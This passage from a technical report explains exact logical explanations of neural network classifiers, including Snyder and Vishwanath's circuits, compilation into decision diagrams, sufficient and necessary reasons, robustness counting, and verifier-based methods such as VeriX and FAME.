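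On the middle dataset, the circuit of the nine-layer network was an OR of six linear inequalities. The OR is false only where all six inequalities fail, so the network assigns False exactly to the points inside a convex region with at most six straight sides. The six inequalities completely describe the network's decision function using 18 numbers, three for each inequality.

In a figure caption, Snyder and Vishwanath contrast this circuit with the network's roughly 700,000 parameters, which implies that the circuit is about forty thousand times smaller. But their appendix lists 1,743 parameters for this architecture and a theoretical capacity bound of 709,558, so they probably confused the two. The circuit is therefore about a hundred times smaller than the network, which is still a large reduction.

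*Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) had already shown that the decision boundary of a ReLU network can be written as an OR of ANDs of linear conditions, and that this formula reduces to a pure OR if every hidden unit has a positive effect on the output. Snyder and Vishwanath placed no such restriction on their weights, so the simple form of this circuit came from the data and the training.

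This simplicity is fragile on the hardest dataset, where going from six layers to nine raised the number of boundary states from 19 to 144 and so raised the maximum number of atoms almost sixtyfold. These counts may also be too low because they come from a grid search. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs no grid because it builds each region from the weights, adding inequalities layer by layer. However, this is the exponential-time method that Preto and Finger later replaced.

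### A bound on overfitting

A network can label its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Snyder and Vishwanath define generalisation error as the difference between a network's accuracy on the training set and its accuracy on the whole distribution the examples came from. They argue that a short logical circuit is a reason to expect this error to be small.

The argument uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen ways. If a class has a low VC dimension and one of its members still fits a large training set, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

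For classifiers that share one Boolean formula and differ only in their weights, a theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum from 1995 gives

$$\text{VC dimension} \le 2k \log_2(8eds)$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718….

- $k$ is the number of adjustable weights in the formula.
- $s$ is the number of distinct inequalities, which for these circuits is the square of the number of boundary states.
- $d$ is the largest number of weights multiplied together in one term of an inequality. Weights from successive layers multiply, so $d$ is at most roughly the depth of the network.

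Having few boundary states keeps $s$ small, but the effect on $k$ matters more because $s$ is inside a logarithm. If two neurons in a layer always switch on and off together at the decision boundary, one neuron can replace both. If the neurons of a layer never vary independently there, the whole layer can be removed. Only the remaining weights count towards $k$.

| Hidden layers | Bound from the architecture alone | Simplest data | Middle data | Hardest data |
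|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,400 | 18 | 380 | 1,870 |
| 6 | 101,000 | 74 | 252 | 806 |
| 9 | 710,000 | 74 | 335 | 22,000 |

The bottom row shows the importance of $k$. Solving the formula for $k$ with any $d$ from 1 to 9 gives 13 to 17 weights for the middle dataset and 500 to 590 for the hardest one. The logarithm, by contrast, at most roughly doubles.

Snyder and Vishwanath estimate that the generalisation error is at most $\sqrt{\text{VC}/m}$ for $m$ training examples. The nine-layer network would need 33,500 examples to bring this bound below 0.1 if its VC dimension is 335, and 71 million if it is 710,000.

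Snyder and Vishwanath acknowledge that the theorem applies only to a class of classifiers chosen before training, whereas they read the form of the formula off the trained network. If the class could be chosen after training, anyone could choose the one that contains only the trained network. That class has a VC dimension of 0, so this would "prove" that any network generalises perfectly. The numbers in the table are therefore an informal measure of complexity and give no guarantee about accuracy on new data.

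They also describe the bounds as extremely robust to increasing depth. This is true of the first two datasets, but on the hardest one the bound rises from 806 to 22,000 between six and nine layers. It is still orders of magnitude smaller than the bounds they compared it with, which are based on the sizes of the weights. Those bounds showed a spike in complexity after about 1,000 training steps that the circuit bound missed.

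Independent evidence supports measuring complexity at the boundary. Piwek and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same 600 points in the plane, one normally and one adversarially (on inputs altered to make it fail). The normally trained classifier had 491 boundary pieces and a test accuracy of 99.65%, while the adversarially trained one had 254 pieces, a test accuracy of 100% and a more robust boundary. The simpler boundary may still not be readable, because it has at least 254 boundary states, for which Theorem 2 allows a circuit of more than 60,000 atoms.

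### Single digits inside a two-label classifier

For images, Snyder and Vishwanath used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each training label gave only the image's group, not the digit it showed.

Each image has 784 pixels, far too many for a grid search. The researchers therefore put an extra linear layer of four to six neurons in front of each network, which reduces every image to four to six numbers, and searched a grid over those numbers. Because the layer is linear, the atoms are still linear inequalities in the pixels. But the researchers built these networks to suit the method, and the circuits of ordinary image classifiers could be much larger.

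Every gate in such a circuit is a classifier, since it is true or false for each image. Snyder and Vishwanath counted how often each gate was true for images of each digit to find out what it did. They report that the gates near the output "virtually always" picked out individual digits. In one network, trained on 50,000 images with 98% training accuracy and 94% validation accuracy, the gates matched the digits so closely that they could describe the network's logic in plain English.

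Another network, with a test accuracy of 93%, had a stranger circuit. One gate separated the two groups almost correctly but failed on many 7s. An OR with a second gate, true for both 7s and 0s, corrected the 7s but also made the result true for 0s. An AND with a third gate, false for 0, 1, 2 and 3, then removed the 0s. Snyder and Vishwanath could not explain why the circuit included the 0s in the first place. The circuit of network B also contained a bracket that was unnecessary for its Boolean function, so extra steps like these may come from the way the network's weights convert into a formula.

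The researchers had time for 21 runs, with different architectures and numbers of training images, and almost every run produced a slightly different circuit. They say that most of the circuits were interesting and that they chose which ones to show by whether they fitted on a page. These examples are therefore biased towards short circuits, which are probably also the easiest to put into words.

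The gates have a firmer basis than their names. If the grid search found all the boundary states, the circuit gives the same label as the network for every possible image, including ones that show no digit. A name like "fours" only summarises a correlation between a gate and the digit labels of one set of images. A gate that responds to some stroke common in fours could show the same correlation.

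### Replacing a memorised part

One network is an example of how the name given to a gate can be wrong even when the circuit is exact. Snyder and Vishwanath trained it on only 1,000 images, and it classified all of those correctly but only 78% of the test set. Its output was an AND of two gates. The first separated most of the digits but had trouble with fours, which should be false. The second was false for fours, so its purpose seemed to be to exclude them.

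| Classifier | Training fours labelled True | Test fours labelled True | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate alone | 9% | 48% | not reported |
| Both gates (the original network) | 0% | 45% | 78% |
| First gate and the replacement | not reported | 9% | 83% |

On the training images, the second gate removed every four that the first had let through. On the test images, it lowered the share of fours only from 48% to 45%. The name "excludes fours" therefore described the gate accurately only on the training set, although its inequality-based formula was the same for both sets. Snyder and Vishwanath concluded that the gate had memorised the training fours.

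They then trained a separate network to tell fours from the digits 5–9, using 250 of the original 1,000 training images, and replaced the second gate with it. The share of test fours labelled True fell to 9%, and test accuracy rose to 83%.

This is much better evidence for the name than a tally, because it tests a prediction. If the second gate had also been excluding 0s or 1s, removing it would have let those digits through, and accuracy should have fallen unless the replacement happened to exclude them too. Instead, accuracy rose by five points, so excluding 4s was probably the gate's only important function.

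The drop in misclassified fours is less informative on its own. Using an AND to add a good detector of fours to almost any classifier would reduce that number, even if the classifier had no part for fours. The replacement was also trained on labels that distinguished fours from other low digits, information the original network never had. Replacing some other gate, or adding the new network without removing anything, would have been a useful control, but the paper reports only the one replacement. The researchers used the test images both to diagnose the fault and to measure the improvement, and measuring it on a third set would have been cleaner.

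Snyder and Vishwanath's claim that the fours account for most of the generalisation error seems too strong. About a tenth of MNIST images are fours, so getting 45% of them wrong lowers accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. The gap between training and test accuracy was 22 points. Fours were responsible for about a fifth of that gap, twice their share of the images, and most of the other errors remained after the repair.

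The repair also changed the circuit without changing the network's neurons. It supports a claim about what one part of the formula does, but it can't show that any group of neurons in the original network served to exclude fours.

### Heartbeats

No other group appears to have repeated the digit experiments. Later work on exact logical representations has mostly dealt with how large they are and how long they take to build. For example, Preto and Finger compared three construction methods on randomly generated networks, which have learned no task and so contain no concepts to name.

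The most direct extension was Snyder and Vishwanath's *Interpretable Factorization for Neural Network ECG Models* (2020). They trained a network to tell normal heart rhythms from other ones using a single heartbeat from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Its accuracy was 74%, compared with the low 80s for other models on the original task, where they could use whole recordings.

This time they did not break the network down into linear atoms. They expanded only its last two hidden layers and treated the output of a five-neuron layer as the input, again with a grid search. The resulting parts are themselves neural networks, and the score is the smallest of the values that three of them produce:

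$$N(x) = \min(\phi_b(x), \phi_c(x), \phi_d(x))$$

A heartbeat therefore counts as normal only if all three parts classify it as normal, which is a logical AND. The part with the smallest value determines the label, so the researchers sorted the heartbeats by which part had the smallest value. They overlaid the heartbeats in each group and looked for common shapes. The formula specifies exactly how the parts combine, but each part remains a black box that a person has to interpret from the pictures.

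The researchers accidentally left out a processing step that turns upside-down recordings the right way up, and the resulting inverted heartbeats allowed a partial check on these interpretations. When they split $\phi_d$ further, one of its parts dealt with inverted heartbeats and another mostly with upright ones. The split matched a real property of the data that was not in the labels. This is still a correlation, though, and this time the researchers did not replace a part to test it.

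Snyder and Vishwanath wrote that the method "works, but it's fragile," and judged it not ready for clinical use. They had to keep the last layers narrow to limit the number of on/off combinations, and they expected the method to fail on a boundary that approximates a circle with many short pieces. They also knew of no theory that could be used to predict when a network will have interpretable parts.

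## What can be proved once a network is compiled into a tractable Boolean circuit?

Snyder and Vishwanath had to search a grid for boundary states because their networks take real numbers as inputs. A second exact method avoids this search, but it only works for networks in which every input is 0 or 1 and every neuron is a step unit. Each neuron in such a network is a Boolean function, so the whole network is one too. Shi and colleagues convert this function into a tractable circuit, which a program can use to answer questions about all possible inputs without checking them one by one.

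### From neurons to a circuit

The neuron from the first section outputs 1 exactly when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$. To compile it, a program sets the inputs in a fixed order and works out how the output depends on the remaining inputs. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, the total so far is 1.15. If $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 1, it is 0.95. In both cases the neuron outputs 1 only if $C$ is 0, so the program merges them into one test of $C$. If $A$ and $B$ are equal, their shared value is the output and $C$ doesn't matter.

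The result is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph that tests one variable at a time, in the same order on every path, until it reaches 0 or 1. This neuron's diagram has four tests and no weights. Testing $C$ first instead of last gives the neuron's rule from the first section,

$$[\text{NOT}\ C\ \text{AND}\ (A\ \text{OR}\ B)]\ \text{OR}\ [C\ \text{AND}\ A\ \text{AND}\ B]$$

The next step is to join the neurons' circuits in the same way as the neurons themselves, with the output of one feeding into the next. For example, three step units can compute XOR. The first hidden neuron outputs 1 if $A + B \ge 1$, the second outputs 1 if $A + B \le 1$, and the output neuron requires both. Joining their circuits gives

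$$(A\ \text{OR}\ B)\ \text{AND}\ (\text{NOT}\ A\ \text{OR}\ \text{NOT}\ B)$$

This is already an exact logical circuit for the network. But if the network is large, answering questions about it from a circuit in this form is almost as hard as answering them from the weights.

### Decomposability and determinism

We can't multiply the fractions of inputs that make each bracket true to get the fraction that makes the joined circuit true, because both brackets depend on $A$ and $B$. Each bracket is true for three quarters of the inputs, so multiplying gives 9/16, but with only four inputs the correct fraction must be a multiple of 1/4.

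An AND gate is decomposable if its parts share no variables. The fraction of inputs that make the gate true is then the product of the fractions for its parts. Decomposability also makes it easy to check satisfiability, meaning whether any input makes the circuit true. $A$ and NOT $A$ can each be true, but not together. Parts that share no variables cannot conflict in this way, so a program can check each part separately.

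An OR gate is deterministic if no input makes more than one of its parts true. The fraction of inputs that make the gate true is then the sum of the fractions for its parts. $A$ OR $B$ is not deterministic, and adding $1/2$ and $1/2$ gives 1 because it counts the input with $A = B = 1$ twice. Rewriting it as $A$ OR (NOT $A$ AND $B$) gives the right answer, $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$.

The XOR circuit has both properties when written as ($A$ AND NOT $B$) OR (NOT $A$ AND $B$), and the fraction is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. For the single neuron, the part with NOT $C$ contributes $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$ and the part with $C$ contributes $1/8$, for a total of $1/2$, or four of the eight inputs. Because the program visits each gate only once, its running time depends on the size of the circuit, not on the number of possible inputs. The program can also fix some inputs before counting, which gives the exact value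 of Koriche and Bounia's local relevance when all inputs are equally likely.

Every OBDD has both properties. A test of $X$ that leads to $f_1$ if $X$ is true and $f_0$ if it is false is the same as ($X$ AND $f_1$) OR (NOT $X$ AND $f_0$). The two parts cannot both be true, and the diagram never tests $X$ again. A sentential decision diagram (SDD) is more general because it branches on formulas instead of single variables, and for some functions it is exponentially smaller than any OBDD.

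Shi and colleagues compile the joined circuit into an SDD gate by gate, from the inputs to the output. Combining two SDDs with AND or OR takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. But the diagrams can grow at every gate, so the whole compilation can still take exponential time.

Compilation probably cannot be fast for every network. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine questions users might ask about a classifier, including how many inputs get a given label, which features the classifier ignores, and whether raising an applicant's income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. All nine have fast algorithms for decision trees. For networks of step units, none of them does unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Compilation does the slow computation once, so that each later question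 can be answered quickly.

Compilation also removes differences that come only from the weights. Once the variable order is fixed and all possible merging is done, a Boolean function has exactly one OBDD. Networks A and B had different circuits under Snyder and Vishwanath's method, but on 0/1 inputs both compile to the same diagram, which tests $x_1$ and then either $x_2$ or $x_3$. This makes it easy to prove that two networks agree, but the diagram doesn't show how either network computes its answer.

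### Reasons for one decision

The simplest reason for a decision is a set of input values that forces it. Let $f$ be the decision function, $x$ an input and $S$ a set of features. The values $x_S$ are a sufficient reason if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S$$

and no smaller set contained in $S$ has this property. Logicians call such a set of values a prime implicant. "Minimal" here means that every value in the set is needed, so one decision can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths.

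*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines the complete reason for a decision as the OR of all its sufficient reasons. In a later tutorial, Darwiche uses the complete reason to derive necessary reasons, which many researchers call contrastive explanations. With Boolean features, a necessary reason is given by a minimal set of values such that flipping all of them changes the label. It is an OR because at least one of these values must stay the same to preserve the decision.

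For the neuron with $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0$, which outputs 1, the reasons are as follows.

| Kind of reason | For this decision | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | $A$ AND $B$; $A$ AND NOT $C$; $B$ AND NOT $C$ | Every input with these values gets the same label |
| Complete | ($A$ AND $B$) OR ($A$ AND NOT $C$) OR ($B$ AND NOT $C$) | True for exactly those inputs that share a sufficient reason with this one |
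| Necessary | $A$ OR $B$; $A$ OR NOT $C$; $B$ OR NOT $C$ | Reversing all the values in one of them changes the label, and reversing only some of them does not |

Every necessary reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If the two shared none, reversing every value in the necessary reason would leave the sufficient reason intact, so the label would stay the same.

A necessary reason guarantees a different decision only for the exact change it specifies. Darwiche and Hirth give the example ($X$ AND $Y$ AND $Z$) OR (NOT $X$ AND NOT $Y$ AND $Z$). When all three inputs are 1, reversing $X$ alone or $Y$ alone changes the label, but reversing both leaves it the same, because the classifier then has a different sufficient reason for the same decision.

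The 2020 paper also uses "necessary reason" in a stricter sense, to mean a decision's only sufficient reason. The neuron's decision in the table has no necessary reason in that sense, but it has three under the later definition, which this report uses.

With an OBDD, a program can find the complete reason in linear time, even if there are exponentially many sufficient reasons. In Darwiche and Hirth's method, wherever the circuit has the form ($X$ AND $f_1$) OR ($\text{NOT}\ X$ AND $f_0$), the program first adds a third option, $f_1$ AND $f_0$, which doesn't change the function. It then deletes every condition that is false for the given input. For the neuron, the added option is $A$ AND $B$, which satisfies both branches of the test of $C$. Because $C$ is 0, the program deletes the branch with $C$, which leaves the complete reason in the table. Without the added option, deleting that branch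 would also have removed the sufficient reason $A$ AND $B$.

The complete reason can be uninformative when features have more than two values. Darwiche describes a decision tree that divides age and body mass index (BMI) into intervals and returns yes for a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The complete reason is that the patient is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30, which only repeats the patient's own intervals. The general reason is more informative because its conditions can cover several intervals. In this case it is "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25", so the patient can tell that a higher BMI would not have changed the decision.

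### From one decision to the whole classifier

The reasons for one decision can sometimes prove something about decisions the classifier has not yet made. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or home town, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

One of their examples is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission has two sufficient reasons, "good grades and exam" and "good grades and rich town". The first contains no protected feature, so the decision about Lisa is not biased.

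The second reason nevertheless proves that the classifier is biased. Since the reason is minimal, good grades alone don't guarantee admission, so the classifier must reject some applicant with good grades. That applicant cannot come from a rich town, because good grades and a rich town together guarantee admission. Changing only the home town would therefore get the applicant admitted.

The same kind of argument can prove that a classifier's decisions do not depend on a particular feature. Every sufficient reason for a decision by the two loan networks involves only income and debt, so age can never change a decision. A probe that predicts age perfectly from the networks' activations could not have shown this. The proof does not show whether income or debt correlates with age among the bank's applicants, because the decision function contains no information about who applies.

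### Three white pixels

Shi and colleagues tested their method on 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, with each pixel either black or white. Their networks had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, followed by a single output neuron. They trained the networks with sigmoid units, a smooth version of step units, and replaced these with step units before compiling.

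The compiled circuit exactly matches the network with step units, which can differ from the network that was trained. *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) reports that switching to step units lowered a similar network's accuracy from 99.73% to 99.22%, so at least one test image in 200 got a different label.

Shi and colleagues' network for telling 0 from 1 had an accuracy of 98.74%, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one correctly classified 0, the shortest sufficient reason consisted of three white pixels. If these three are white, the network outputs 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are, so it labels at least one eighth of all possible images as 0. The shortest sufficient reason for a correctly classified 1 had more pixels, with patches of black pixels on the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

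The researchers used these reasons to fool the network. They kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest to make the image look like a 1, and the network still labelled it 0. They did the reverse with the reason for the 1 and found similar examples for other pairs of digits. An ordinary search for such images has to try out changes until one fools the network, whereas a sufficient reason guarantees that the label will stay the same however the other pixels are filled in.

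Questions about the whole function gave similar results. Most pixels, when turned on, could change the label in only one direction, which Shi and colleagues took as a sign that the network's behaviour was still fairly simple. The network ignored many pixels along the right and bottom edges because its filters never reached them. It also ignored a block nearer the middle, whose pixels fed into only one unit in the second convolutional layer. The compiled circuit proved that the output never depended on that unit for any image, while an ablation could show this only for the images tested.

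### Counting how many pixels must change

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of inputs whose reversal changes the label. It equals the size of the smallest necessary reason. In an OBDD, a program can calculate it as the length of the shortest path to the opposite label, counting 1 for each branch that disagrees with the input and 0 for every other branch. For the neuron with $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0$, the shortest path has length 2.

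Averaging robustness over all inputs requires counting the inputs at each level of robustness. Shi and colleagues start with the formula for all inputs labelled 1 and keep only the inputs that still satisfy it after any single reversal. These have a robustness of at least 2. Repeating the step leaves those with at least 3, and the process continues until no inputs remain. In the neuron's case, four inputs have the label 1. One remains after the first step and none after the second, so three have a robustness of 1 and one has a robustness of 2, for an average of 1.25. The inputs labelled 0 have the same average.

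The researchers applied this to two networks that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2. The networks had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Mean robustness, all $2^{256}$ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
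| Mean robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

Shi and colleagues stress that the two networks are similar in accuracy but very different in robustness, and they prefer the first. The first network is more than three times as robust as the second over all possible images, but only 1.7 times as robust on the test images. The second network also makes about 1.7 times as many errors, so accuracy alone would have led to the same choice.

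The two averages differ because they are taken over different images. Almost all of the $2^{256}$ possible images look like television static, with about half the pixels white and no shape. These images dominate the exact average, but no collection of handwritten digits contains anything like them.

Tang and colleagues object that the average over all images is "not practically meaningful". They averaged over images from the dataset instead and got values from 1.83 to 7.87 for ten networks that distinguish 0 from 1. But they describe the dataset as a uniform random sample of all possible images, which would make their average an estimate of the one they reject. The gap between 11.77 and 4.47 in Shi and colleagues' first network shows that digits are far from a uniform sample, which is why the average over the dataset is more useful.

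### Do sufficient reasons answer an unnatural question?

A similar objection applies to the three white pixels. Someone who asks why the network read an image as a 0 probably wants to know what distinguishes it from a 1, not what would happen if the other 253 pixels were noise. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, note that many researchers distrust tests that replace part of an input, because the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the data and the result depends on the replacement values.

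The second half of this criticism does not affect an exact sufficient reason, which holds however the gaps are filled. The first half is less damaging to a sufficient reason than to the averages, because a statement that is true of all images is also true of all digits, while an average over all images can be far from the average over digits. The network would misclassify a real handwritten 1 that had those three white pixels. Its high accuracy suggests that such 1s are rare, which is presumably why training never corrected the rule.

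A reason that is minimal over all inputs may not be minimal on a smaller domain. Perhaps two of the three pixels are enough to determine the label of every real digit, and the third matters only for images of static. The exact reason would then be longer than necessary for anyone who only cares about digits.

The best argument for these reasons is that they show what the network ignores. Shi and colleagues conclude that their network learned only which pixels best separate 0s from 1s in the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits. The fooling images are strong evidence for this. A person would call them clear examples of the other digit, and if the network had learned the shapes, its output would have to depend on at least some of the remaining pixels. However, three pixels are a much less satisfying explanation of why the network succeeds on ordinary digits.

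Pixels may also be the wrong units for stating a reason. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) defines sufficient reasons over a network's internal concepts, on the grounds that people find these easier to handle. The guarantee then starts from the concepts' activations and doesn't establish what in the image produced them.

The guarantee that a sufficient reason exists depends on inputs having a fixed size. If every image has 256 pixels, the whole image is always sufficient, so it must contain a minimal sufficient part. Weinbauer and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when one input can contain another. The text "great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so no part of "great" can guarantee a positive label in every text that contains it. In a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% were part of another molecule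 with the opposite label.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

If some combinations of features can never occur, a reason need not hold for them. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, leave the classifier undefined on impossible inputs. If $\kappa$ is a formula for the possible inputs and $\varphi$ is the formula for the label 1, the sufficient reasons for that label become the prime implicants of

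$$\kappa \rightarrow \varphi$$

that match the input. This formula is true for every impossible input, so an impossible input can never be a counterexample. Existing programs can then find the reasons without modification. It might seem just as natural to use $\kappa$ AND $\varphi$, which assigns the label 0 to impossible inputs, but this has the opposite effect. Every impossible input becomes a counterexample, and the reasons become as long as they can be.

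In one example, a company decides which students to interview based on four courses. It interviews anyone who took Knowledge Representation and either Logic or Probability, so a student who took Logic and Knowledge Representation gets an interview. The university requires everyone who takes Knowledge Representation to take Logic or Artificial Intelligence, and everyone who takes Artificial Intelligence to take Probability. Given these rules, Knowledge Representation alone is a sufficient reason for the decision. The classifier would reject a student who took only that course, but the rules ensure that no such student exists. If the university changed its rules, this shorter reason could stop being sufficient even though the classifier stayed the same.

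Gorji and Rubin prove that for every sufficient reason that ignores constraints, there is one that takes them into account and uses the same values or fewer. But constraints can create several equivalent reasons. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that ignoring dependencies between features can produce exponentially more reasons, many of them redundant, and that finding a reason that avoids this redundancy is computationally much harder.

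*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier assigns the label 0 when features $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and either value alone is a sufficient reason. If $a = 1$ with $b = 0$ is impossible, then $b = 0$ occurs only when $a = 0$, so the paper discards $b = 0$ as the less general reason. The paper calls a decision universally fair only if all its remaining reasons are fair, so whether a decision qualifies can depend on which combinations of feature values someone has declared impossible.

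Constraints on the inputs are sometimes written down, as university rules are, but nobody has a formula for which images look like a handwritten digit. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) observes that most work on formal explanations assumes that every input is possible, and that the real constraints are usually unknown. One solution is to infer rules from the training data. In the paper's experiments, this made sufficient reasons shorter and contrastive explanations longer. Both effects make sense, because excluding inputs removes counterexamples to sufficient reasons and also removes some of the small changes that would have altered the label. However, a rule that fits all the training data can still fail on a new input, and the proof then doesn't cover that input.

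Another way to restrict the inputs is to consider only those close to the one being explained. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a minimal sufficient explanation within a ball of stated radius around the input, and *FAME* (2026) guarantees its explanations only for small perturbations. This restriction excludes most static, but also the fooling images, which differ from the original digit in many pixels.

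The radius also affects how much such an explanation can reveal. If changing a digit's label takes at least five pixel flips and the region allows only four, every image in the region has the same label, so the minimal sufficient explanation is the empty set. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't identify any pixel that the decision depended on.

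## How large a network can be explained exactly?

The digit networks that Shi and colleagues compiled have 256 input pixels but only 59 neurons: 49 in the first layer, nine in the second and one at the output. Explaining a larger network can take more time or memory than is available, and the size at which this happens depends on how much the explanation has to cover. Building a tractable circuit for the whole decision function takes the most computation, while finding a sufficient reason for a single decision takes less, especially if the reason only has to hold for inputs close to the original one.

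### Where the cost comes from

A ReLU network with $n$ hidden neurons has $2^n$ possible combinations of on and off neurons. An exact method has to account for every combination that occurs in the domain, even if it can dismiss most of them in groups.

In a network of step units, the same growth can occur inside a single neuron. A compiler that sets the inputs one by one has to keep track of the total so far, and after $k$ inputs there can be $2^k$ different totals. But two totals only need separate treatment if the remaining $n-k$ inputs can lead to different outputs, and those inputs have at most $2^{n-k}$ sums of their own. The number of cases therefore peaks about halfway through. Shi and colleagues give the resulting bound for the neuron's OBDD as

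$$O(2^{n/2}) \text{ nodes}$$

where $O$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". For 256 inputs, $2^{n/2}$ is about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

The bound is much lower if the weights $w_i$ and the threshold $T$ are integers. The compiler then needs only

$$O(nW) \text{ nodes}, \qquad W = |T| + \sum_i |w_i|$$

because there are at most about $W$ different totals at each of the $n$ steps. With 256 inputs and no number above 99, $nW$ is at most 6.5 million.

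Rounding any weights to a fixed number of digits and multiplying by a power of ten turns them into integers, but each extra digit makes $W$ about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tried this on single neurons that take all 256 pixels of an image and classify it as 0 or 1. The neurons averaged 97.8% accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to compile them ran out of memory. The circuit is also exact only for the rounded neuron, which may label some images differently from the original.

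The table lists worst-case results that Shi and colleagues prove or cite.

| Problem | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a neuron | NP-hard | A fast method would also give a fast way to find an input that satisfies any Boolean formula |
| Decide whether altering one decision takes at least $k$ changes | coNP-complete | One altered input can refute the claim, but confirming it means ruling out every such input |
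| Decide whether average robustness reaches $k$ | PP-hard | A fast method could decide whether most inputs satisfy a formula, which no single input can settle |

The proof for average robustness starts with any formula $f$ and adds a new variable $\ell$ to form $f$ AND $\ell$. Every input that satisfies this new formula has a robustness of exactly 1, because reversing $\ell$ alone makes the formula false. The sum of these inputs' robustness therefore equals the number of solutions of $f$, so a fast way to compute the average would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula.

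A program can analyze one decision by searching for a counterexample, while calculating an average requires counting. Search programs can handle larger networks, but a compiled circuit can be used to answer more kinds of question.

These results describe the hardest cases, so they don't establish how much computation a particular trained network requires. No neuron in Shi and colleagues' digit networks has more than nine inputs, so compiling each neuron was easy and any difficulty came from joining them. The architecture alone did not determine the size of the circuit. Of the two networks for telling 1 from 2, one had an SDD with about six times as many nodes as the other's.

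### Asking a solver instead of building the circuit

You can find a sufficient reason without a circuit for the whole network by repeatedly checking whether any input in the domain keeps the chosen values but gets a different label. If none does, the chosen values are sufficient.

A SAT solver answers such questions for Boolean formulas. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles arithmetic, so it can represent the two cases of a ReLU. A neural-network verifier is built specifically for questions about networks.

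Network A shows how the loop works. At the input $(1, 1, 1)$ it outputs True. The program starts with all three values fixed and tries to free them one at a time.

| Inputs free to vary | Can the label become False? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | No, the score is always 0.5 | Leave $x_1$ free |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Yes, at $(1, 0, 1)$ | Fix $x_2$ again |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | Yes, at $(0, 1, 0)$ | Fix $x_3$ again |

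The result is the sufficient reason $x_2$ AND $x_3$. One pass is enough because freeing more inputs can only add counterexamples, so a value that the program had to keep at one step can't become unnecessary later. The answers are the same whether the inputs can only be 0 or 1 or can also be any real number in between.

If the program tries $x_3$ first, it frees $x_3$ and ends with $x_1$ AND $x_2$ instead. In a larger network, one order can also lead to a much longer reason than another. *FAME* therefore distinguishes a minimal explanation from a minimum explanation, which has the fewest features possible. It also notes that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

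Testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass would be faster, but it can give a wrong answer. In network A, either $x_1$ or $x_3$ can vary alone without changing the label, but if both vary, the input $(0, 1, 0)$ gets a different label.

A verifier can often check whether the predicted label can change without listing the network states. It first calculates a lower bound on the predicted label's lead over any other label across all allowed inputs. If that bound is positive, no counterexample exists. Otherwise it picks a neuron, considers the "on" and "off" cases separately, and calculates a tighter bound for each. This can still take exponentially many cases, but a good bound may rule out counterexamples in a huge number of states at once.

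### VeriX and its successors

*VeriX* (2022) uses a verifier called Marabou to run this loop on fully connected and convolutional networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing, with a limit of 300 seconds per question. An MNIST digit requires one question per pixel, so a single explanation could take 65 hours if every question reached the limit.

In the explanations for traffic signs, the essential pixels were in the arrow for "keep right" and in the number for "50 mph". For signs with irregular dark shapes, such as "road work", they were in the white background. These explanations hold for all images within a stated distance of the original, whereas Shi and colleagues' three white pixels guarantee the label whatever the other pixels are.

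VeriX+, the successor presented in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), saves time by testing several features together. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, the program frees every feature in it after one check. If not, it splits the batch in half and tries again. This gives the same explanation as testing features one by one in the same order. Another version uses the QuickXplain algorithm, which can find smaller explanations but takes longer. The paper evaluates explanations by their size and the time needed to compute them, and suggests usefulness to people as a measure for future work.

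*FAME* goes further by giving up exact answers from the verifier. For every other class $i$, it calculates an upper bound $b_i$ on that class's lead over the predicted class at the original input, and the most that each feature $j$ could add to that lead, $c_{ij}$. A group of features $G$ can vary freely if

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in G} c_{ij} \le 0 \qquad \text{for every other class } i$$

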